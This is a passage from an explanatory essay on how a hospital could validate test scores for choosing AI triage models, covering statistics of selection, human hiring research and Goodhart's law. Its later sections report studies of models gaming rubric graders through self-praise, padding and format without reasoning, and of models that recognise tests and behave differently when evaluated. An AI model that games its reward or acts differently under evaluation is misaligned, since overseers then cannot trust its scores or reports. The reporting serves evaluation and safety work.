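| Expected performance, rx | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Spread around it, √(1 − r²) | 0.954 | 0.714 |
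| (rx − c) / √(1 − r²) | −0.42 | 0.56 |
| Probability of being good at triage | 34% | 71% |

With a correlation of 0.3, the outstanding score doubles the model's chances, but the model is still more likely than not to fall short.

The share of suitable models matters as much as the correlation. If 60 per cent of models were good enough, instead of 16 per cent, a model with the same score would have an 81 per cent chance of being good enough, with the correlation still at 0.3. A hospital that has no idea what share of models could do the job therefore can't turn a score into a probability, even if it knows the correlation exactly.

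The formula assumes that expected performance rises in a straight line with the score and that the spread around the line is the same at every score. Scores that bunch near a test's maximum would break both assumptions. The formula also assumes that the hospital's candidates resemble the models used to estimate the correlation.

### What the mistakes cost

The hospital can make two mistakes, accepting an unsuitable model or rejecting a suitable one. If these cost A and R, and the model is suitable with probability p, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)A and rejecting it has an expected cost of pR. Accepting is cheaper when

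p > A / (A + R).

If a wrong acceptance costs four times as much as a wrong rejection, the hospital should accept only a model that is more than 80 per cent likely to be suitable. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the score that the model needs:

x > (c + z√(1 − r²)) / r,

where z is the point with a share p of the normal distribution below it. For 80 per cent, z is 0.84.

| Costs | Probability needed | Score needed, r = 0.3 | Score needed, r = 0.7 |
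|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejection costs four times as much | 20% | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Equal | 50% | 3.33 | 1.43 |
| Wrong acceptance costs four times as much | 80% | 6.01 | 2.29 |

About one model in a billion would score six standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.3 and stakes like these, no realistic test score alone can justify installing a model. The same score could still justify a lower-stakes next step, such as a supervised trial, because wrongly admitting a model to a trial does much less harm than wrongly installing one.

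### Noisy measures and narrow fields

A correlation calculated from real data usually needs adjusting before it goes into the formula. Random errors in either measure make the observed correlation smaller than the true one, an effect called *attenuation*:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of test × reliability of criterion).

Suppose the true correlation is 0.7, the test has a reliability of 0.8, and doctors' judgements of the right triage category have a reliability of 0.6. The hospital will observe a correlation of about 0.48. It should correct only for the unreliability of the doctors' judgements, which means dividing by √0.6 to get 0.63, because it will be choosing models with the actual test, errors included. This correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If the same doctor marks both the reasoning and the category, and likes one model's style, both marks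 will rise and the observed correlation may be too high.

The second adjustment is for *range restriction*. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, cites an average correlation of 0.73 between tests across 591 language models. A hospital would never consider most of a collection like that. If the models on its shortlist have only half the spread in test scores (u = 0.5), the correlation among them is

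r′ = ur / √(1 − r²(1 − u²)) = 0.365 / √(1 − 0.533 × 0.75) ≈ 0.47.

A given score still predicts the same performance, but the shortlisted models differ less in their scores, so a larger share of the difference in their performance comes from other things. The formula again assumes that score and performance have a straight-line relationship with constant spread around the line, and that whoever drew up the shortlist used the test score itself.

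If the hospital had measured the correlation only among models that earlier buyers had chosen for their high scores, it would instead have to raise the figure before applying it to a wider range of models. Psychologists who study hiring have made this correction for decades, and a dispute over it has changed their best-known result.

### What cognitive tests predict about people

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarizes 85 years of research on hiring and reports a correlation of 0.51 between tests of general mental ability and job performance. The figure came from US Employment Service studies of its General Aptitude Test Battery in jobs of medium complexity. The average correlation in those studies was 0.28 before any corrections. Correcting for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings raised it to 0.36, and also correcting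 for range restriction raised it to 0.51.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, accept the first correction and reject the second. Hunter had assumed that applicants' scores were 1.5 times as spread out as those of the employees in the studies. The employers had not used the test to hire these people, so hiring could have narrowed the spread only indirectly, through whatever they had used instead. Hiring the top half of applicants on the test itself would reduce the spread of scores to 60 per cent of the original. Hiring on an interview that correlates at 0.5 with the test would leave at least 90 per cent of the spread, unless the employer took fewer than one applicant in ten. Hunter's figure would require the employers' hiring method to correlate with the test at 0.8 or more, which Sackett and colleagues consider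 implausible.

They found that researchers across the field had made the same mistake of estimating the narrowing from studies of applicants, where it can be large, and applying that estimate to studies of current employees, where it is usually small. A follow-up article by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), estimated that about 80 per cent of studies used current employees. The revised estimate of the correlation for mental ability was 0.31, but the correlation varies between settings and would be below 0.13 in about a tenth of them. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) used only studies from this century, covering 40,740 people, and estimated the correlation at 0.22.

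For an applicant who scores two standard deviations above average on the test, these revisions lower the probability of performing more than one standard deviation above average in the job from 51 per cent to 34 per cent, and then to 28 per cent.

Other researchers dispute the lower figures. Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, object that the case against the old corrections is mainly conceptual and needs empirical evidence. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, cite an earlier analysis that found similar uncorrected correlations in studies of applicants and of employees, 0.23 and 0.21, which suggests similar narrowing in both. They also argue that Hunter's correction suited the test's original purpose. Careers advisers used the test to help people from the whole workforce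 choose among jobs, so that was the relevant pool. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, a reply to other critics, Sackett's team says it supports correction when researchers have the information to correct properly.

The stronger objection is that the correlation between reasoning scores and job performance depends on how performance is measured. Cucina and Hayes report uncorrected correlations for four kinds of reasoning test, which ranged from 0.11 to 0.20 against supervisors' ratings and from 0.32 to 0.47 against simulations of the work. Because these figures are uncorrected, the dispute over range restriction cannot explain the gap. Supervisors may miss much of what makes someone good at the core tasks, or the simulations may resemble tests and leave out much of the job. A hospital that judged its models by nurses' ratings could likewise get a very different coefficient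 from one that judged them by patients' outcomes.

The argument continued in 2025, when six critics jointly published *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues). Some revisions have also gone upwards. In 2006, Hunter, Schmidt and Le estimated that earlier work had understated the correlation by about 25 per cent. Both sides could also be partly right about different periods. In *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates* (2024), Steel and Fariborzi analysed 649 coefficients from four periods and found that the correlations fell steeply, even before correction. They attribute the fall to rising education, which has made the applicants for any one job more alike, and conclude that many estimates will go out of date.

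In the revised rankings, measures specific to the job did best on average, with 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.40 for tests of job knowledge, which is a reason for the hospital to test a model on samples of triage work before relying on a general reasoning test. Indirect narrowing may also be more serious for models than for people. If the hospital shortlists models by general capability and halves the spread on that measure, the reasoning scores keep 90 per cent of their spread when the two measures correlate at 0.5, a high value for two different hiring measures. They keep only 73 per cent when the correlation is 0.79, the average between benchmarks in Zhu's data.

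### Why a human coefficient does not transfer

The hospital can't apply 0.31, or any other coefficient established on people, to a model that takes the same test. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that psychologists validate a test on a sample that should represent the people it is for. Those people share many abilities that the test never measures. For example, nearly every applicant for a nursing job can see that someone in the waiting room has gone grey, so this ability explains little of the difference between good and bad nurses, and reasoning can explain more. A model may lack this ability altogether, and a coefficient established on people doesn't account for that.

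Reasoning ability may also affect performance differently in AI systems than in people. Cucina and Hayes argue that mental ability helps people partly by helping them learn the job. Unlike a bright new nurse, a model whose parameters stay fixed after installation won't learn triage over its first six months unless its developers have given it another way to retain what it learns.

Finally, a test may not measure the same thing in people and in models. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that evaluators must check for *measurement invariance*, meaning that the test's questions relate to the underlying trait in the same way in both groups. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that a standard personality questionnaire failed this check when given to three language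 models. The models tended to agree with statements and also with their opposites, and their answers did not group into the five traits found in people. The questionnaire still scored well on a common measure of internal consistency, so the usual reliability check would not have revealed the problem. Reasoning tests have right answers and may transfer better than personality questionnaires, but an evaluator would have to show that.

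### A validation study for the triage role

To get its own coefficient, the hospital would have to score a range of models on the reasoning test, measure how well each performs at triage, and compare the two.

The study should start with cases from actual arrivals, including nights and winter weeks, with the nurses' notes unedited. Dangerous conditions are rare, so the hospital should include more of them than a random sample would, and then weight the results to reflect all arrivals. Suppose 400 of 20,000 arrivals had a dangerous condition, and the study takes 200 of those patients and 300 of the rest. A model that correctly assesses 80 per cent of the first group and 90 per cent of the second would score 86 per cent on the study's cases but 89.8 per cent on all arrivals. The hospital should report the 80 per cent separately, because dangerous conditions are too rare to affect the overall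 average much.

Different people should score the reasoning and the results. The doctors who decide which category was right should work from the patient's later record, without seeing the model's category or its reasons, which might persuade them. The people who grade the reasoning should not know what happened to the patient, because failing to mention an aortic tear looks worse once the grader knows the patient had one. Neither group should know which model it is judging.

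The test and the criterion can also overlap in content. *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (2025) had models estimate the severity of people's depression from interviews. When the interviews asked directly about the diagnostic criteria that defined the right answer, the models' estimates correlated with it at 0.90. When the interviews covered people's life histories instead, the correlation was 0.56 for one model and 0.63 for another. The hospital would create a similar overlap if it gave marks in its rubric for choosing the right urgency category and then used those marks to predict the category.

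Historical records cover only part of the role. The criterion for working with patients or noticing trouble unprompted would have to come from a supervised trial in the department.

### Whether the process score adds anything

A process score might correlate with triage performance only because capable models do well at everything. The hospital will already know how often each model's answers on the test cases were right, and it should ask whether the process score improves on a prediction from that. Psychologists call this *incremental validity*. If the output score correlates with role performance at r₁, the process score correlates with it at r₂, and the two scores correlate with each other at r₁₂, together they explain this share of the variation in performance:

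R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²).

Suppose r₁ is 0.5 and r₂ is 0.4. The output score alone explains 25 per cent of the variance. If the two scores correlate at 0.7, adding the process score raises this only to 25.5 per cent, which would hardly justify grading the reasoning. If they correlate at 0.2, it rises to 34 per cent. A process score that looks useful by itself can therefore add almost nothing or quite a lot, depending on how much it overlaps with what the hospital already has.

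The process score should also improve on predictions based on general capability. The hospital could add Epoch AI's capability index, which now covers 41 benchmarks, to the prediction at no cost. Some narrower tests have passed such a check. *CivWorldBench* (2026), which tests forecasting in simulated worlds, reports that its scores track real-world forecasting better than general capability alone does.

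Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, got a more mixed result for tests of common sense. They tested 23 models on four well-known benchmarks and eight other tasks that should require common sense, such as tracking what a character falsely believes. They checked whether adding the benchmark scores improved predictions of performance on those tasks that were based on model size and on tests of grammar, mathematics and science. The benchmarks helped consistently with only a few of the tasks, most clearly false beliefs and physically plausible stories, and predicted sarcasm poorly. Revised versions, in which researchers filtered or paraphrased the original questions to fix known problems, predicted no better than the originals. The hospital should therefore not assume that a more carefully written rubric will have a higher validity coefficient.

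The result can also depend on how the analyst runs the test. Zhu fixed the hypotheses in advance and examined twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools. Those four did not form a separate factor, but three factors predicted a model's score on them better than one general factor did, reducing the squared error by 0.037 on a scale where the total variance is 1. That advantage appeared with linear methods and reversed with methods based on decision trees. The hospital should write down its method, and how large an improvement it would consider worthwhile, before it looks at any results.

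### Too few independent models

The hospital can collect thousands of cases but not thousands of models. With 12 models, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.83, so the test could be anything from useless to excellent. To distinguish a correlation of 0.3 from zero, the hospital would need at least 44 models.

Even that count is right only if the models are independent, and versions from one developer share data and training methods. Gevers and Daelemans deal with this by predicting each family of models from the others. If a relationship holds only when the same family is in both the data used to make the predictions and the data used to test them, it may reflect that family's traits. They had 23 models but only six families, so they treat those results as descriptive. Hospitals could pool their studies to get more models. Comparing cases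 within each model would provide far more data, but it would not show which model to buy.

### Separating the sources of error

The hospital can't tell from a single reliability figure whether to add cases, graders or repeated runs. *Generalizability theory*, a method from educational testing, divides the variation in scores among its sources. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel et al., 2026) applied it to more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. The paper models each score as an overall average plus effects for the benchmark, the model's architecture, the contributor who submitted it and the way it was tuned and packaged. It also includes interactions among these effects and a residual.

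| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1% |
| Contributor | 8.6% |
| Architecture | 4.2% |
| Tuning and packaging | 1.9% |
| Interactions that involve the benchmark | 14.8% |
| Other interactions | 12.5% |
| Residual | 15.0% |

The benchmark's own share is large because some benchmarks are harder than others. This does not disturb a ranking, since a hard benchmark lowers every model's score. The interactions with the benchmark do disturb it, because they make a model do relatively well on one benchmark and badly on another. The reliability of a ranking is

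G = stable variance / (stable variance + error variance).

The stable part is everything tied to the model but not to the benchmark, which comes to 27.2 per cent. The error is the interactions with the benchmark plus the residual, which come to 29.8 per cent. If the whole residual is error that averages out, a ranking on one benchmark has a reliability of 27.2 / (27.2 + 29.8), or about 0.48. Averaging over six benchmarks divides the error by six, which raises the reliability to about 0.85.

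When models are judged against a pass mark, the benchmark's difficulty also counts as error, because a model might pass only because the questions were easy. The same calculation then gives 0.27 for one benchmark and 0.69 for six. Sets of triage cases would differ less than these benchmarks do, but the hospital would still need more cases to apply a pass mark fairly than to rank the models.

Hardy and colleagues also re-ranked the models on an estimated general factor, after allowing for these influences. About 90 per cent of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1 per cent did. Some of this change occurred because the general factor differs from the leaderboard's average. Still, a buyer who picks the highest scorer relies on the part of the ranking that changed most. Many of the 4,000 entries were modified copies or mixtures of a few base models, so the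 sample is less varied than its size suggests.

In the hospital's study, the sources would be models, cases and graders. Suppose stable differences between models have a variance of 10, and the variance is 30 for models doing better on some cases than others, 5 for graders favouring particular models, and 20 for everything else. With n cases and g graders who all read every case, the reliability of the ranking is

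10 / (10 + 30/n + 5/g + 20/(ng)).

For 20 cases and one grader, this is 0.57. Increasing the cases to 100 raises it to only 0.65, while using four graders for the original 20 raises it to 0.77 with less reading. More cases cannot remove one grader's preference for a particular model. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) also recommends checking whether scores hold up when evaluators reword the prompt, repeat the run or change the software tools. The hospital could include each of these as a further source of variation.

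### Minimum requirement, ranking or diagnostic aid

The hospital can use a process score as a minimum requirement when the role requires the process and other strengths cannot make up for its absence. A low score can be informative even when the correlation is weak. With r at 0.3, a model two standard deviations below average has only a 5 per cent chance of being good at triage by the earlier standard, so the hospital loses little by rejecting it if other models are available. The test must be long enough that models below the required rate rarely pass. Suppose the pass mark is naming the dangerous alternatives in 95 per cent of cases. A model with a true rate of 90 per cent would pass a test of 20 cases about 39 per cent of the time, and a test of 200 cases about 1 per cent of the time.

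Ranking models by the score requires more evidence. The score has to predict performance among models as similar as those on the shortlist and add to what the hospital can already learn from their outputs. The gaps between models also have to exceed the measurement error. With a reliability of 0.8, two models need to be about 1.2 standard deviations apart before the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that the difference is real. If the top three are closer than that, the hospital would do better to choose among them on price or on a trial.

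A score that doesn't predict how well a model will perform in the role may still help staff find faults. Separate marks for each criterion might show that a model seldom asks about medication, so that nurses know to check medication or the developer can fix the fault. This use doesn't require scores to correlate with performance across models, but the written reasoning must reflect what the model is doing. It is also the safest use of the score when the hospital has tested only two or three models.

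### After an update

When the developer replaces the model with a new version, the old version's scores no longer describe the system in use. The hospital should run the new version on the same cases as the old one, along with some new cases that neither the developer nor the model could have seen. It should compare both the reasoning and the categories. Suppose that, out of 500 cases, only the old version is right on 25 and only the new version is right on 15. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 15 per cent of the time, so it would justify testing more cases before deciding. The hospital also has to recheck its graders, since a new writing style may please or confuse them. It has to recheck any part of the role that the update could have affected, such as the model's decisions about when to refer a patient to a doctor.

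When a new version of the system is released, the rubric, the patients' outcomes and the estimate of how reliably doctors judge urgency can usually be reused. The validity coefficient can also be reused for a while if the new version resembles the models in the original study. It needs re-estimating once new models score outside the range of the old ones, or once developers begin training on the test or something close to it, because the relationship between score and performance may then have changed.

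## What happens when systems are trained or selected on the score

A validity coefficient describes the models in the study that produced it. What a high score means can change when buyers choose models for their scores or developers train models to score well. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

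Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four effects that go by this name.

| Form | What happens | Example in triage |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The highest scorers owe part of their score to lucky errors | The top model happened to get the most generous graders |
| Extremal | Selection reaches a range where the usual relationship no longer holds | Longer lists of diagnoses are better up to about ten conditions, but the winner lists sixty |
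| Causal | Someone raises the score by a route that does not raise quality | A developer trains the model to write longer answers |
| Adversarial | Someone with a different goal acts on the score | A developer who wants the contract tailors the model to the hospital's rubric |

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so length correlates with quality, but lengthening an answer does not make it more informative.

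### The best of 100 candidates

The regressional effect can be calculated. Suppose that models' true quality G has a standard deviation of one unit, and that the score M adds an independent error that varies just as much. If both follow a normal distribution, the score has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1), or 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5 units above average. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread, so on average half of any lead is quality:

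E(G | M) = M / 2.

The winner is therefore only about 1.8 units better than average.

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Quality of the truly best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The score exaggerates the winner's lead, but a larger field still produces a better winner. A hospital that knows the test's reliability can correct for the exaggeration, here by halving the lead. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, since Bayes' rule is enough. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* questions whether it belongs under Goodhart's law. That objection seems fair, because the relationship between score and ability has not collapsed in this example.

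Selecting more strictly on a score can do harm if a few errors are very large. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the correlation between score and quality among the top scorers only. If errors are normally distributed, this correlation falls towards zero as selection becomes stricter, but extremely slowly. If errors follow a power law, which makes huge ones much more common, the correlation can become negative, and further selection then lowers quality. They suggest that in such cases, choosing fewer than the top 14 per cent could be counterproductive even with an overall correlation of 0.99.

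Suppose that one model in 100 triggers a fault in the hospital's grader that adds ten units to its score, whatever its quality. Among ten candidates, the fault rarely appears, and the winner is on average 1.0 unit better than the average model. Among 100 candidates, there is a 63 per cent chance that a model wins by triggering the fault, and the winner's average advantage falls to 0.8 units. Halving the winner's score does not help, because it no longer contains much information about quality.

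### Why training presses harder than selection

A developer who trains a model on a score can find such a fault even if no untrained model triggers it often. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a grader gives each a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a widely used version, in which the adjustment for answer i depends on its advantage

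Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards),

with the mean and standard deviation taken over answers to the same question. Suppose that 15 of 16 answers earn the same reward and the last earns slightly more because it praises itself. Its advantage is √15, or about 3.9, whether the bonus is ten points or a tenth of a point. A small bias in a grader can therefore have a large effect when nothing else separates the answers. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model for 10,400 steps, with 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step. That comes to more than five million scored answers, compared with 100 candidates in the earlier example.

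### What models learn from a rubric

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained the small model Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini grading every answer against a rubric. Every 20 steps, they had both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade Qwen3-8B's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first, but after about 240 steps the stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2 per cent and began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising, to 72 per cent. On science questions, the stronger grader's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak. A merely stricter grader would have given lower marks throughout, so strictness cannot explain why the scores moved in opposite directions.

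Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its reward without doing better at what the reward is supposed to measure. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes, mistakes by the grader and gaps in the rubric. To study grader mistakes, the researchers took criteria that the training grader had newly marked as satisfied and had a panel of three leading models, none of them used in training, judge the same answers. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the share of these new credits that the whole panel rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not trend upwards. About a third of the wrong credits went to answers that met only one part of a two-part criterion. A grader could make the same mistake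 with a triage rubric that asks for both an aortic tear and a finding that would distinguish it from a heart attack.

A stronger grader did not make up for what the rubric left out. In the medical run with the stronger grader, the panel of three models preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8 per cent of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

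Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics' weighting is the cause. Criteria for including something carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, and criteria for being correct or leaving something out carried 8.6 per cent. If a rubric gives ten points for mentioning a condition and deducts two for a false statement about it, a false mention still earns eight. The evidence is correlational, and they trained only one model in each set-up. The rubrics scored whole answers, not reasoning traces. But a written differential diagnosis is similar to those answers, and it is easier to list what a good one contains than every way a bad one could mislead.

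In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased the grader to study the effect. In each of eight training runs, the grader gave a bonus for certain words, a certain layout, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six runs. With the self-praise bonus, its score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, fell from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without an added bias raised it to 47.4. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, and tended to begin earlier when the rewarded feature already appeared more often in good answers, perhaps because training reinforced the two together.

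A second benchmark will not always reveal the damage. In the instruction-following runs, the model trained with the self-praise bonus fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on a test of that skill. Yet it scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers in pairs, while the model trained without the bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge shares some of the preferences the model had learned to satisfy. A hospital that checks one model grader with another could miss a similar decline if the two graders share preferences.

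Models can also learn the form of good reasoning without reasoning well. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that answered questions about charts and was rewarded only for using the required format. Its reward rose 4.7-fold, while its accuracy rose 1.1-fold. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to write critiques like those people had written. When the reward counted only how many of the points in the human critiques it covered, the model produced too many critiques. When the reward also took account of irrelevant points, the model eventually began to repeat identical critiques, and its reward for the process rose while its reward for correct verdicts fell. Anyone scoring a model on how well it weighs objections would want to check for both excessive and repeated critiques.

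### Rewarding steps and rewarding answers

Developers can reward a model for its final answer or for each step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on school mathematics. A model trained on final answers got 23.5 per cent of problems wrong, and one trained to imitate human solutions got 22.3 per cent wrong. The approaches differed more in how often a right answer followed from faulty steps. This happened in 12.4 per cent of right answers for the best model trained directly on final answers, compared with 3.8 per cent for the best model trained on step labels. The 12.4 per cent figure is uncertain, since it falls to 2.1 per cent if both raters had to find a mistake and rises to 22.8 per cent if only one did.

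In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels for individual solution steps and trained a grader on them. The grader estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities to score the solution. Choosing the highest-scoring of many solutions solved 78.2 per cent of a set of difficult problems. On recent science and mathematics examinations, this method solved 72.9 per cent of problems, compared with 63.8 per cent for a grader trained on final answers. The step-trained grader's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from, so its score remained a useful guide to correctness under selection on that scale. But the study did not train the model that wrote the solutions on the grader's scores, which would have been a much harder test of the grader.

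How a developer combines the step scores also matters. If every good step earns points, a model can raise its score by adding steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this with a formula that rewards each step by the logarithm of its estimated probability of being correct. An extra step can then only lower the total or leave it unchanged. Ten steps with a probability of 0.9 each total −1.05, and twenty total −2.11. This favors fewer and safer steps, so the model may leave out a useful but uncertain one.

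DeepSeek tried step rewards while developing R1 and abandoned them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), its reasons were that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and judge, and that using a model to judge them "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and requires retraining. For reasoning tasks, R1-Zero instead got its rewards from fixed rules that checked the final answer and the format. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that human reasoning patterns might limit what a model discovers, which is a reason not to prescribe a process.

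By November 2025 DeepSeek was rewarding reasoning again. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a grader to give proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, because a proof often has no final answer to check. At first the grader's reward depended on how close its score was to an expert's, so it could earn the full reward for rejecting a bad proof even if it invented the faults. They therefore trained a second grader to check whether the faults were real, and multiplied the first grader's reward by the second's rating. They also kept retraining the first grader on harder proofs as the proof-writing model improved. With a large amount of computation, the final model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Human experts marked those proofs, so the result does not depend on the graders used in training.

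Much current work combines the two kinds of reward. *VeriGate* (2026) describes answer rewards as reliable but uninformative about individual steps, and learned step graders as informative but open to bias and hacking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends *potential-based shaping*, in which each step earns the change in an estimate Φ of how sound the solution is so far. In the simplest version, the rewards over T steps add up to

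(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_T − Φ_{T−1}) = Φ_T − Φ₀.

If every finished solution has the same final value of Φ, this total is the same for all solutions to a problem, and only the reward for the answer distinguishes them. The model therefore gains no extra reward overall from padding a solution, or from reaching a right answer by sound reasoning instead of a lucky mistake. A developer who wants sound reasoning for its own sake has to reward it separately and accept the risk that the model will hack that reward.

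### Cases the model has seen and tests it recognises

Test cases can enter the training data without anyone intending it. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish *test data contamination*, in which the training data include the test cases or near-copies, from *task contamination*, in which they include many examples of the same type. Suppose 30 per cent of the hospital's cases were in a model's training data, and the model gets all of those right but only 60 per cent of the others. It scores 72 per cent, but the hospital should expect 60 per cent on new cases. Yang and colleagues addressed this kind of overlap by restricting their science test to the 368 prompts that did not appear in their training data.

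A leaked rubric may do more damage than leaked cases. A model that has seen a case can repeat a differential diagnosis for that case, but a model trained on the rubric may learn to mention an aortic tear and blood thinners for every patient with chest pain. This habit would also raise its score on cases written later by the same people.

New cases offer no protection if the model can tell that it is being tested. Researchers have found that models sometimes recognise tests and that some behave differently when they do. A model may write a careful differential for a tidy case with every fact supplied, but a cursory one for a hurried note at three in the morning. Models can also mistake real work for a test, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it took a real company's systems for a simulation. The hospital could reduce the difference in behaviour by giving test cases the same format as live ones and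 mixing them into the ordinary queue, with safeguards to keep an invented patient from affecting real care. If the model's reasoning is consistently longer or more cautious on cases labelled as tests, the test score probably overstates how well it will work at night.

### Whether a process is harder to fake than an answer

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists step rewards as "harder to hack" than rewards for final answers. This claim has some merit, because a model that chooses among five triage categories at random will be right a fifth of the time but is very unlikely to produce a relevant differential diagnosis by chance. *VeriGate* takes nearly the opposite position, that answer rewards are hard to hack when the check is trustworthy.

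The disagreement largely depends on who or what checks the answer. Persuasive writing can sway a reader of a differential diagnosis, and the training runs above suggest that models learn to do this, but it cannot sway a program that compares an answer with a known result. A computer-checked proof in Lean is very hard to fake. A triage category is also hard to fake if doctors later compare it with the patient's record without seeing the model's reasons. A persuasive paragraph marked by a language model is much easier to fake.

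Hidden variants of a case make a good score harder to fake, whether by guessing or by using a template. The hospital could take one case and write three more versions, in which the leg is swollen, the heart tracing is abnormal, or the pain began after lifting a box. If the four versions need different categories and there are five to choose from, random guessing gets all four right only 0.16 per cent of the time (0.2⁴). A template that mentions every dangerous condition will also fail if the rubric requires the ranking of those conditions to change with the facts. Variants only offer this protection if the model has not seen them and they differ in ways that matter. A model trained on thousands of such sets may learn how the variants tend to change instead of learning the medicine.

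Training on answers has a different weakness: the reasoning can deteriorate or vanish while the answers stay good. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a model rewarded for format and for picking the better of two research ideas. Late in training, its output shrank to nine tokens with no reasoning left, and its rewards recovered to their earlier level. This may be acceptable if a role needs only the choice, but it would leave a triage nurse unable to check the model's reasons.

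### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct protection is to keep the evaluation score out of training. Mahmoud and colleagues could detect the hacking because the model never received the panel's verdicts as rewards. But a developer who withholds the score gives up what may be its best training signal, and independent graders are expensive. The stronger grader that Yang and colleagues used cost 20 times as much as the one in training, so they could afford it only for periodic checks. A developer can also select on the score without training on it, for example by training twenty versions and submitting the one that does best on the hospital's test.

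Developers can also stop training before the harm outweighs the gain. *DeepSeek-R1* reports adding rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of one training stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside grader. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers with the rubric hidden. This gap stopped narrowing within about 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the training grader's score kept rising.

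Yang and colleagues hid a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no single criterion was always rewarded. Hiding about half raised the average score the stronger grader gave late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent in science. The change takes almost no work to make, but it only slowed the decline, and the science score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins. The hospital could do the same by adding penalties for false statements and needless length, though its doctors would have to write the penalties and someone would have to check for false statements.

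Fresh cases help against contamination, and the drop in score from old cases to new ones gives a rough measure of it if both sets are equally difficult. The hospital needs many new cases to detect that drop. If a model scores 90 per cent on old cases and its true rate on new ones is 80, a sample of 50 new cases has a margin of error of about 11 points and could easily miss the difference. With 400 the margin is about 4 points, but doctors have to judge all 400, and the cases stop being fresh once a developer has seen them. Fresh cases also do not help if the developer has trained on the rubric, because the model's scores on that rubric will be too high even on new cases.

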